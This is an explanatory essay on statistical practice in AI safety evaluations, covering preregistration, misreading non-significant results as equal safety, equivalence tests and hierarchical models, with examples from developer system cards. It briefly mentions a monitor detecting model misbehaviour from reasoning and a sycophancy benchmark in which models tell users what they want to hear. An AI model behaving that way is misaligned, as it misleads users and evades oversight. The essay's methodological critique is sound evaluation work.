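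OpenAI is more forthcoming in a passage on monitoring. On one test of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, Sol seemed to do worse than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the decline was highly uncertain because each of Sol's data points rested on only two to five cases of the behaviour, and that some of the bootstrapped error bars were misleadingly small. In its later card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the number of coding tasks and of flagged runs, so readers can calculate a p-value.

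Anthropic prints margins of error with some of its scores, such as those for the harmful requests discussed earlier, but the summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes most changes in words. Anthropic reports that in longer conversations the model improved on biological weapons, regressed on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, and was comparable to Opus 5 on child safety and mental health. The mix of good and bad results suggests that Anthropic didn't simply select the flattering ones. But the summary gives no p-values or thresholds for these changes, so its readers can't tell how many of the three changes would be significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

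### Preregistration

Researchers can limit their own choices by publishing a plan, called a preregistration, before they see the data. For a model comparison, the plan would specify the benchmark, the number of questions, the checkpoint or the rule for choosing it, the judge, the baseline, the main test and any correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers can still run other analyses afterwards, as long as they label them as exploratory.

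On 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts of how often the model would misbehave in real use, made with the method behind OpenAI's simulated deployment. Their hypotheses included that the simulation would beat a simple baseline, which assumed that each category's rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and that it would beat forecasts from OpenAI's benchmarks of challenging prompts.

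The plan also specified the test. For each category, the team calculated how much better or worse the simulation's forecast was than its rival's. If neither method is better, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine categories give 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of them in which the simulation does at least as well on average as it actually did.

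After the release the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on it looked at the results. Later they found two mistakes. The forecasts from challenging prompts contained a programming error, and one of the previous model's rates had been copied as 74 incidents per 100,000 answers instead of 267.7. Correcting either one made the simulation look worse in comparison. The paper gives the one-sided p-values for all three stages:

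| Stage | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts from April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

In the final analysis, 24 of the 512 combinations were at least as favourable to the simulation, which gives the p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues write that this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. It would also fail a Holm correction for the two hypotheses, which requires the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025. A paper without a registered plan could still have presented it as a plain success at the 0.05 level. The results did not support the primary hypothesis, which was about the previous model's rates.

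The paper's most prominent result is more favourable. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the prompts in 16. Focusing on large changes is reasonable because the direction of a tiny change is mostly noise, but the registered accuracy tests used every category. The paper reports both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the cut-off.

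The plan also corrected for multiple comparisons. Another hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur above a certain rate. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any, so it accepted a 0.5% chance of missing each one, which is Bonferroni's method. It assumed that its audit would notice anything that happened at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would happen 20 times on average and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time, so the team used that rate as the threshold. The audit found nothing new. This conclusion depends on the assumption about what the audit would notice, which the team supported with a single earlier example.

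Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. In March, GPT-5.4 had no public users, so nobody could have looked at how they used it or how it behaved with them. For the April forecasts, readers have to trust the team's statement that it had not looked at the data. A developer who registers a plan to run an existing benchmark on a finished model asks for the same trust, since running the test privately first may take only minutes. Outside evaluators could make that trust unnecessary by withholding the questions until the developer has registered its plan and named the checkpoint.

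## When no significant difference is taken to mean equally safe

Selective reporting makes gains look larger than they are. Developers can also obscure a regression, even when they report every result, by treating a non-significant fall in a score as no fall at all. The ASA warns against this in its sixth principle. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) that a non-significant result can mean that any difference is negligible, or that the difference matters but the test was too small or too noisy to detect it.

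Researchers often confuse a non-significant difference with no difference. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding took it to mean that there was no effect.

Suppose a new model's true safety score is 90% and the old model's is 94%. With 200 independent questions per model, a test at the 0.05 level would miss this regression about 68% of the time. With 2,000 questions per model, it would almost never miss it. So if "not significant" is taken to mean "equally safe", a developer who tests on fewer questions is more likely to report a less safe model as equally safe.

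A developer who has made a real improvement can't prove it with a weak test and loses some credit, which is a reason to test more. When a weak test misses a regression, the users of the less safe model are the ones harmed.

### "Comparable" in OpenAI's August 2026 update

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, in ChatGPT. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares them with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous ChatGPT model, on prompts chosen to be difficult. It reports that Sol "performs comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content.

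The gloss helps readers understand what "comparably" means. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a fall on extremism from 0.933 to 0.925 without commenting on significance. But the gloss also shows that OpenAI's evidence for comparable safety is a failure to find a difference.

Extremism is one of the "comparable" categories. The score went from 0.943 to 0.906, so the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 9.4%. OpenAI gives no question count. With 200 independent questions, the calculation would be:

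```
change                      0.906 - 0.943                             =  -3.7 points
standard error              √((0.943 × 0.057 + 0.906 × 0.094) / 200)  =   2.6 points
95% confidence interval     -3.7 ± 1.96 × 2.6                         =  -8.9 to +1.5
p-value                                                               =   0.16
```

The interval runs from a fall of about nine points, which would more than double the failure rate, to a small improvement.

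The actual test may have been much smaller. All six extremism scores in the table match whole numbers of safe answers out of 53, the same count that fitted the July card. If 53 is right, Sol failed five times and its predecessor three times. The interval would then run from a fall of 13.8 points to a rise of 6.3, and Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.72. That is hardly evidence of either a regression or equal safety.

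The gore results show how much the number of questions affects whether a change counts as a difference. Luna is "comparable" except on gore, where its score rose from 0.827 to 0.865. That 3.8-point change counts as a difference, while Sol's 3.7-point change on extremism does not. The gore benchmark would need roughly 700 questions for Luna's change to be significant at the 0.05 level in an unpaired test.

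### A 14-point gain and "no significant differences"

The same card introduces tests of how the models treat users under 18. OpenAI lists gains on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, where Sol scored 0.865 and the June update 0.725. It then says that performance was broadly comparable to that of the GPT-5.5 versions and that "no statistically significant differences were observed".

Taken literally, this limits how many questions there can have been. A 14-point gap is non-significant in an unpaired test at the 0.05 level only if

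n < 1.96² × (0.725 × 0.275 + 0.865 × 0.135) / 0.14² ≈ 62

On eating disorders, where the score rose from 0.635 to 0.808, the limit is about 50.

The printed scores don't fit such a small test. No set of 61 or fewer questions, with one answer to each, can produce both 0.725 and 0.865, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. The prompts may come in families, or the models may have answered each one several times, so that a few hundred answers carry as much information as 60 independent ones. OpenAI may have corrected its threshold for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests (six categories and two models) would raise the limit to about 130 questions. OpenAI may have tested something else, such as the average over all six categories, or only whether any score had fallen. A drafting error is also possible.

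If the test was too weak to detect a 14-point gain in this category, it would also have missed a 14-point loss. Sol's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.937 to 0.921, and a reader can't tell whether the test in that category was any more sensitive.

### The self-harm regression

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing a regression, which it calls statistically significant, and for checking whether the same problem appeared with real users. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that complied with policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the violation rate tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments with real users, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy.

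The year before, OpenAI had warned in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that online measurements like this one have "wide error bars", because bad responses are extremely rare and the experiments are relatively small. Suppose one model breaks the self-harm policy in one response in 10,000, another does so twice as often, and each gives 100,000 responses. The difference would reach significance only about 45% of the time. "No increase observed" may therefore be another non-significant result. Both findings could also be correct, because the simulated users were adversarial and most real users aren't.

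The 2025 card also has better wording for an uncertain regression. For GPT-5.1 Instant, OpenAI wrote that early online data showed a regression on emotional reliance, with low statistical confidence, and that it was working on improvements. Readers learn the direction of the change and how far to trust it, both of which "comparable" would have hidden.

### Small regressions that add up

Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a decline that builds up over several releases. On sexual content involving minors, the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.991, the June update 0.939 and the August version of Sol 0.922. OpenAI's August comparison covers only the drop from 0.939 to 0.922, which was not statistically significant.

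The scores are consistent with a test of about 116 questions, with an answer or two missing for some models. If so, the number of failures rose from one to seven to nine. The p-value is about 0.07 for the first increase and 0.8 for the second, but about 0.02 for the whole change from May to August. A developer that compares each new model only with the previous one could find no significant difference each time, even as failures rise substantially over several releases.

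May is an inflated baseline, however, because its score was the highest of the six models in the table and was probably partly due to luck. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.829. A developer can avoid both the drift and a lucky baseline by choosing one reference model in advance and comparing every later model with it.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Drug regulators face the same problem when a company wants to show that a new drug works about as well as an old one. Since 1985, US regulations have required the report of such a trial to "assess the ability of the study to have detected a difference". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

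A non-inferiority test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The analyst starts by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin, and tests that assumption against the data. For safety scores, the analyst calculates the 95% confidence interval for the new score minus the old one, and the new model passes if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin. A small, noisy test gives a wide interval, which makes the model more likely to fail, so the developer has a reason to add questions to the test.

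An equivalence test also rules out a large change in the other direction. The usual procedure is called "two one-sided tests". In the running example, model B scored one point above model A on 1,000 questions each, with a standard error of 0.543 points. With a margin of two points, the two tests are:

```
Is B worse by 2 points or more?     z = (1.0 + 2.0) / 0.543  =   5.5     p < 0.0001
Is B better by 2 points or more?    z = (1.0 - 2.0) / 0.543  =  -1.84    p = 0.033
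```

Both p-values are below 0.05, so the models are equivalent within two points. The ordinary test could not show that they differ (p = 0.07). Checking whether the 90% interval (0.1 to 1.9) lies within the margins gives the same result. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) asks for a 95% interval instead. That interval reaches 2.1, so the models would narrowly fail to qualify as equivalent.

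Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). Two of the examples below come from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without "scaffolds", the software that lets a model work in several steps. The study registered an equivalence margin of two points in advance.

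| Comparison | Change in score (points) | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B against model A | +1.0 | No | Yes |
| ReAct scaffold (the model alternates between reasoning and acting) | −0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Map-reduce scaffold (the software splits each task among several calls to the model) | −7.3 | Yes | No |
| Sol on extremism, if there were 200 questions | −3.7 | No | No |

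The last row is inconclusive, so "comparable" is the wrong word for it. Gringras handles a similar case well by reporting a non-significant effect of −1.0 points on a test of factual recall and adding "though we do not establish equivalence".

A result that is equivalent on average may not be equivalent for each model. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. The average of the two would be a gain of one point.

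For a new model, a non-inferiority test is usually the right choice, since a large improvement is not a problem. An equivalence test is more useful when a developer makes a model cheaper or faster and wants its behaviour to stay the same. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examines a method in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. The scores passed an equivalence test with a margin of three points in 25 of 27 comparisons. The other two, both on capability tests, showed a difference of exactly zero. The paper attributes their failure to the textbook interval, which is unreliable when scores reach the ceiling.

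Most claims of equivalence lack such a test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had a margin set in advance. Models with identical scores can also differ in which questions they get right. In 1,707 comparisons of original and compressed models, 145 pairs had identical scores, but 128 of those pairs got different questions right.

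### How many questions it takes

For two models that answer separate sets of independent questions, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s_A × (1 − s_A) + s_B × (1 − s_B)) / (m + d)²

where s_A and s_B are the true scores of the old and new models, m is the margin and d is the true change, negative if the new model is worse. The first factor, as in Miller's formula, gives 80% power. If both models truly score 94% and the margin is two points, n is about 2,200. For a margin of one point it is about 8,900.

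The true change matters even more than these figures suggest. In the next table, the old model is still at 94% and the margin is still two points.

| True score of the new model | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 95% | 900 |
| 94% | 2,200 |
| 93% | 9,500 |
| 92% | No number is enough, because the model really is worse by the full margin |

By the same formula, a set of 53 questions could reliably rule out only a fall of about 13 points.

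A paired comparison can reduce the number of questions needed. To calculate that number, Singh replaces the sum of the two variances with the share of questions on which the models disagree. If two models that each score 94% disagree on 4% of the questions, about 800 shared questions are enough instead of 2,200.

Singh's tables understate how many questions are needed to show equivalence, because their formula is written as if only one of the two one-sided tests had to succeed. Lakens's formula, which accounts for both, gives about 39% more questions. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the number needed to show equivalence within two points rises from 2,164 to about 3,000. With the corrected formula, showing equivalence takes slightly more questions than detecting a difference at the same margin, whereas Singh writes that it takes fewer.

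### Choosing the margin

The developer has to set the margin before seeing the data and should base it on how much harm they are willing to accept. In medicine, researchers sometimes start from the smallest change patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same when their score improves by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale.

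A developer can translate a change in a safety score into a number of incidents. If a million requests of the tested kind arrive each month, a fall from 94% to 92% means 20,000 more unsafe answers a month. That increase might be acceptable if the answers contain mild profanity and indefensible if they contain instructions for making a nerve agent.

A fixed margin in points also becomes too generous as scores approach 100%. For a model that scores 99.5%, a two-point fall means five times as many failures. Setting the margin as a ratio of failure rates avoids this problem. Tomek and colleagues note that regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their blood levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. With the stricter 95% interval, it would take about 4,900 questions per model to show that failures have risen by no more than a quarter at a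 failure rate of 6%, and about 31,000 at 1%.

Developers will be tempted to pick whatever margin their benchmark can test. Lakens suggested a similar approach for psychology, where theories rarely specify which effects are too small to matter. He proposed that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. The European Medicines Agency rejects this practice for drugs. When a feasible trial can't exclude a relevant difference, the agency wants the company to admit this instead of defining "an arbitrary achievable margin". The agency's rule suits safety benchmarks better, because their margin determines how much extra harm users may suffer, whereas the margin in a psychology experiment mostly determines whether a theory is worth pursuing.

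A margin can also look small only because it is compared with a much larger difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested eight leading models for equivalence within five points, on 62 questions each, and justified the margin by a gap of 30 to 48 points between those models and another group. That margin is reasonable for choosing between groups of models, but on a safety test where the old model fails 2% of the time, it would allow the failure rate to more than triple.

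If a benchmark can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, their scores will be similar, and an unsafe model can pass a non-inferiority test once the scores are measured precisely enough. Ordinary significance tests don't have this weakness. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to distinguish effective treatments from ineffective ones "assay sensitivity", and a trial can demonstrate it by including a placebo group. A developer could do something similar by testing a deliberately weakened model, such as one without safety training, and showing that it scores clearly worse on the benchmark.

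### Who should bear the burden of proof

When a result is inconclusive, a new model counts as equally safe under an ordinary test because no one has proved a regression. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the same result would leave the model counted as possibly worse.

One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they choose the number of questions and hold the data, while outsiders usually can't run a larger test before release. Another is that developers gain from the release, while users bear most of the harm from a missed regression. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the most advanced models, invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

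Under that code, a finding of similarity can reduce a developer's work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories may not have to publish summaries of their safety documents for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". A talk published by FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a developer that demonstrates the safety of its largest model and then has little specific left to do for smaller ones with similar safeguards. If a non-significant difference were enough to qualify, a weaker test would make a model more likely to qualify.

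The main counterargument is cost. Suppose a developer tests 20 independent categories with 2,200 questions each, and the new model is exactly as safe as the old one in every category. The new model has an 80% chance of passing each test but only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. To raise the chance of passing all 20 to 80%, the developer would need about 5,100 questions per category, or more than 100,000 in total. For failures that occur once in 100,000 uses, no affordable benchmark would be large enough.

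Blocking a release can also do harm, because people keep using the old model. A new model that resists jailbreaks far better might be blocked only because the developer couldn't rule out a two-point drop in its gore score. The same European chapter says scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which counts against demanding full proof in every category.

These objections are persuasive about release decisions, but much less so about what developers write. A developer that can't run 2,200 questions on gore can still publish the interval and call the result inconclusive, which requires no further testing. Anyone who writes "comparable" or "no regression" should have to support that claim with a margin. For release decisions, it seems reasonable to require non-inferiority tests where a regression could cause severe harm, and to accept uncertainty elsewhere if the developer monitors the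 model after launch.

### When one change is significant and another is not

Reading "not significant" as "no change" also distorts comparisons between improvements. Suppose two developers each release a new model and test it on 1,000 questions, with separate samples for every model.

```
                    old score   new score   gain   standard error   p-value
developer 1            96%         98%      2.0         0.76          0.009
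developer 2            96%         97%      1.0         0.82          0.22
difference in gains                         1.0         1.12          0.37
```

The results don't establish that developer 1 improved more than developer 2, even though only developer 1's gain was statistically significant. The difference between the two gains has a p-value of 0.37 and a 95% interval from −1.2 to +3.2 points, so developer 2 may well have made the larger improvement.

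Gelman and Stern (2006) named this error in the title of *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Their point also applies to p-values much further apart than 0.049 and 0.051, which fall on either side of an arbitrary line. Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that even p = 0.005 and p = 0.2 would be unsurprising results from two identical experiments. The z values are 2.81 and 1.28. Their difference of 1.53 has a standard error of √2, or 1.41, so its p-value is about 0.28.

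A well-known experiment found that the hormone oxytocin significantly affected how much money people handed over in a game involving trust (p = 0.04) but not in one involving only risk (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, but *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* points out that they never tested whether the two effects differed. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that only 29% of the relevant analyses tested whether a treatment affected males and females differently. In most of the others, researchers just checked which sex had a significant result.

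A reader of OpenAI's August card could easily make the same mistake and conclude that Luna regressed on extremist images but Sol did not. Sol's score fell from 0.982 to 0.950, which OpenAI describes as on par, with no significant difference. Luna's fell from the same baseline to 0.930, which OpenAI calls a minor regression with "low statistical significance". With 200 independent images, the p-values would be about 0.08 for Sol and 0.01 for Luna. But because the baseline is the same, the right test compares 0.950 with 0.930 directly, and its p-value would be about 0.40.

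## Which ASA cautions carry over to comparisons of AI models

Unlike a psychologist running an experiment, someone testing AI models can ask thousands of questions overnight, give every model the same ones and repeat the whole test the next day. All six of the ASA's principles still hold, but some matter more than in psychology and two need adapting.

| Principle | In comparisons of AI models |
|---|---|
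| 1. A small p-value may mean that an assumption is wrong | Matters more |
| 2. A p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true | Applies unchanged |
| 3. No decision should depend only on a p-value threshold | Applies with a change |
| 4. Researchers should report everything they tried | Matters more |
| 5. A p-value does not measure size or importance | Applies with a change |
| 6. A p-value alone is a poor measure of evidence | Matters more |

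Wrong assumptions matter more in AI testing because the tests can be so large. In a study of 40 people, random error is usually much larger than a small bias, but in a test with 50,000 graded answers, a judge that slightly favors one model can produce a tiny p-value even if the models are equally safe.

The ASA's second principle, that a p-value doesn't measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, applies in every field because it follows from the definition of a p-value. But AI developers are better placed than psychologists to calculate the probability that a significant gain is false. To do so, they need to know what share of the changes they test really help. A developer that has tested hundreds of changes could estimate that share by retesting some of them on new questions.

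A psychologist can publish an unclear result and leave the question open, but a developer has to release a model or hold it back. Developers therefore still need a cut-off, and for them the third principle means basing it on expected harm instead of the p-value.

Full reporting matters more in AI evaluation than in psychology because an evaluator can try a different checkpoint, prompt format or judge in an afternoon, and outsiders will never know. It is also easier, since software can log every run.

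The ASA's fifth principle is that statistical significance does not measure the size or importance of an effect. Size is easier to interpret on safety benchmarks than on many psychological scales, which have no natural unit, because a failure rate converts directly into unsafe answers per million requests. But most benchmarks count all failures equally, which makes importance harder to judge, since a one-point gain could mean less profanity or fewer instructions for making weapons.

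Psychologists usually hope for a small p-value, but AI developers are often checking for regressions and hope for a large one. The sixth principle therefore matters more in comparisons of AI models, because a test with low statistical power will usually produce a large p-value even if the model has regressed.

Measuring evidence properly requires comparing two hypotheses. Kaur calculates how much more probable a result is under one failure rate than under another. No failures in 520 prompts is 14 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. When the rates compared are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result is only 1.3 times as probable under the lower rate. Even one failure favours 0.5% over 1% by about seven to one, because a model that fails 1% of the time would usually fail more than once in 520 prompts.

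### Arguments that the cautions don't transfer

Rerunning a benchmark takes little compute, so a developer might repeat the test instead of calculating a p-value. If model B beats model A in all ten reruns, random variation in their answers is an unlikely explanation. But every rerun uses the same questions, judge and checkpoints, so errors from those sources recur each time.

Psychologists who replicate a study recruit new participants. Replicating a benchmark result similarly requires new questions, preferably with a different judge, and a claim about a training method also needs new training runs. Such a replication is better evidence than a single small p-value, but deciding whether the two results agree still takes statistics.

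Reruns can also be expensive, since a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars, as Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A few reruns may also be misleading, because results often vary more between runs than the binomial formula predicts, especially for AI agents, according to Buran and Čadek in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*.

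A significance test is still necessary when all models answer the same questions. Sharing the questions ensures that no model gets an easier set, but a different set might have contained more questions that model B fails and model A passes. Pairing the models' answers by question usually makes the test more sensitive.

The argument about sampling is harder to answer. Nobody drew the benchmark's questions at random from a population of requests, so the population behind the p-value is hypothetical. Manski (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* about medical researchers who report p-values for data that were not randomly sampled.

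Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to measure how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Attackers' prompts might resemble the benchmarks more closely than ordinary queries do, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts to check.

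Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which answers part of the objection because only claims about generalized accuracy depend on a wider population of questions. The error margin for such a claim shows how much the score would vary if the questions were a random sample of similar ones. Biased selection adds error that the margin omits, so the margin should be treated as a minimum. If a gain is unclear even when random sampling is assumed, dropping that assumption can't make it clearer evidence of general safety.

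Finally, two different models almost never have exactly the same failure rate, so a test with enough data will nearly always reject the null hypothesis of no difference. A significant result is still useful because it indicates which model is better. If B is barely better, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level will wrongly favour A slightly less than 2.5% of the time.

A more complete reply is to test whether the difference is large enough to matter. *Moving to a World Beyond "p < 0.05"* (2019), the editorial that called for an end to the term "statistically significant", describes Blume and colleagues' "second-generation p-value". Researchers first decide which differences are too small to matter. The value is roughly the share of the confidence interval within that range. A value of 1 means that the data support only negligible differences, and 0 means that they support only larger ones. If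 two models score 98% and 99% on 1,000 questions each, and differences under one point count as negligible, the value is 0.5, which is inconclusive.

### Intervals and Bayesian estimates

Wasserstein and Lazar list several alternatives to p-values, including confidence intervals, Bayesian methods and decision theory. Confidence intervals are the simplest of these, but Wasserstein and Lazar warn that all the alternatives rely on further assumptions.

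*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends ordinary confidence intervals but acknowledges that Bayesian ones handle small tests in a more principled way. It leaves a Bayesian version of its software for later. It also raises but does not test the question of whether people would ignore well-calibrated intervals.

Bayesian methods can also handle more than two grades. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) estimates the probability of each grade and gives an explicit rule for deciding whether two models differ. A safety evaluator could use this approach to grade refusal, partial compliance and full compliance separately and weight them by harm.

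In NIST's report, language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about data tables and the other about logical fallacies. Using statistical models, NIST found that repeated answers to the same question were more consistent for the table tasks, but results varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator who wants a more precise table score should therefore add questions, while asking each question more often would help more on the fallacy tasks than on the table tasks.

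### A hierarchical model step by step

Safety benchmarks often have several categories of harm, some with only a few dozen prompts. An analyst can estimate each category separately, which gives very wide intervals, or pool them all, which hides any differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise. The simplest one in *HiBayES* estimates a language model's accuracy in several domains, and it works the same way for failures in categories of harm:

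1. The number of failures in each category follows a binomial distribution, with that category's own true failure rate p.
2. The analyst converts each rate to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rate of 2% becomes −3.89 and 1% becomes −4.60. Log-odds can take any value, so the next step can't produce a rate below 0% or above 100%.
3. The categories' log-odds are assumed to come from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This step links the categories, because each one now provides information about the others.
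4. The analyst chooses priors for μ and σ.
5. Software draws thousands of combinations of p, μ and σ, in proportion to how well each combination fits both the priors and the data. A range that contains 95% of the draws for a category is the interval for its failure rate.

The result is called shrinkage, because each category's estimate moves towards the average. If μ and σ are known, the estimate on the log-odds scale is approximately

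estimate = w × category's own value + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the category's log-odds, about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). When a category has few questions, SE is large, w is small and the estimate stays near the average.

Suppose a model fails on 4% of the prompts in one category, while the average failure rate across categories is 2%. The estimate for that category depends on the number of prompts and σ.

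| Questions in the category | Estimate if σ = 0.5 | Estimate if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 2.4% |

Shrinkage is useful if the 4% was bad luck. It reduces the high results that occur by chance and cause false alarms when a developer tests many categories, so Luettgau and colleagues see no need for a separate correction for multiple comparisons. But if the model really got worse in that category, shrinkage hides the decline the evaluator was looking for.

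The choice of priors therefore matters a lot. In the *HiBayES* example, the prior for σ puts 95% of its weight below 0.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. That gap, 1.8 on the log-odds scale, is far larger than this prior implies. Each domain had over 1,000 questions, which was enough data to override the prior, but a safety category with 50 prompts wouldn't have enough.

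The example's prior for the overall score is also unsuitable for most safety tests, because it is centred on 50% and puts most of its weight between 10% and 90%. If a model failed on 2 of 100 prompts, this prior would roughly double the estimated failure rate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, and an analyst would need to do so before using these numbers in a safety test.

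The model also assumes that the categories are similar enough for results in one to improve the estimates for another, which is doubtful for, say, profanity and biological weapons. Like the simpler formulas, it assumes that the questions are independent and the grading is correct, unless the analyst adds levels for dependence and grading errors.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. This is encouraging for small tests, but an estimate that is stable because of the prior can still be wrong.

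*HiBayES* mistakenly treats two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose A fails 20 of 1,000 questions, with a Wilson interval of 1.3% to 3.1%, and B passes all 20 questions on a smaller test, with an interval of 0% to 16%. A's interval is inside B's, so the two would count as equivalent under this rule, although B might fail five times as often as A. Smaller tests give wider intervals, which makes a finding of equivalence more likely, just as it makes "no significant difference" more likely. It would be better to calculate the share of posterior draws in which B's failure rate exceeds A's by less than a margin chosen in advance.

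### Weighing the cost of a wrong decision

None of these methods determines whether to release a model, because that also depends on what each mistake would cost. Kaur derives a rule for this. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Releasing the model is the better choice when

odds that the model is unsafe ≤ 1 / L

If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds that the model is unsafe must be 1 to 100 or lower before release. If the odds start out even, the test has to lower them by a factor of 100. When "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204 prompts, and if they are a hundred times lower, 92,097. If an unsafe release were only twice as bad as a delay, 138 prompts would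 be enough at the 1% and 0.5% rates. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the harm at stake, but the 0.05 threshold is the same whether a benchmark covers swearing or nerve agents.

The rule requires a judgment, made before the test, about how likely the model is to be unsafe. Manski prefers a method that doesn't need this judgment. For each possible true difference between two options, the analyst multiplies the probability of choosing the worse one by the loss this would cause. The product is called regret, and a good rule keeps the largest possible regret small. In many common settings, choosing the option with the better average comes close to the best possible rule.

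For 98% against 99% on 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference was 0.543 points. Treating it as constant, the largest possible regret is:

```
choose whichever model scores higher     0.17 × 0.543  =  0.09 points
switch to B only if p < 0.05             1.03 × 0.543  =  0.56 points
```

Waiting for significance leads to losses up to six times as large, because the developer often keeps the old model when it is worse. By this standard, the developer should choose B even though the p-value is 0.07.

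Choosing between two models also takes far fewer questions than proving that one is better. A test with 80% power to detect a one-point gain misses it 20% of the time, for an average loss of 0.2 points. A developer who picks the higher scorer can keep the average loss within 0.2 points with roughly 210 questions per model, instead of the 2,300 needed for the significance test. Manski reports a similar reduction for a melanoma trial, which enrolled 1,939 patients but needed only 488 for a near-optimal choice of treatment.

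These small numbers are suitable only for choosing between two otherwise similar models when a missed gain is as bad as an unnoticed loss. A developer who wants to announce that B is safer needs stronger evidence, because if two models' true scores differ by one point, the worse model would score higher on 210 questions about a fifth of the time. Manski also says it may be reasonable to favour an existing treatment that is known to work well. An old model with months of safe use has a similar advantage over a new one.

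Manski's example of the opposite case is an early trial of a drug combination for severe COVID-19. Of the patients who received the drugs, 19 of 99 died, compared with 25 of 100 who received only standard care. The researchers reported no benefit because the confidence interval included zero. But doctors had to choose a treatment anyway, and no standard treatment had yet proved notably good. (Larger trials later found that these drugs did not reduce deaths. The better bet on early evidence can still lose.)

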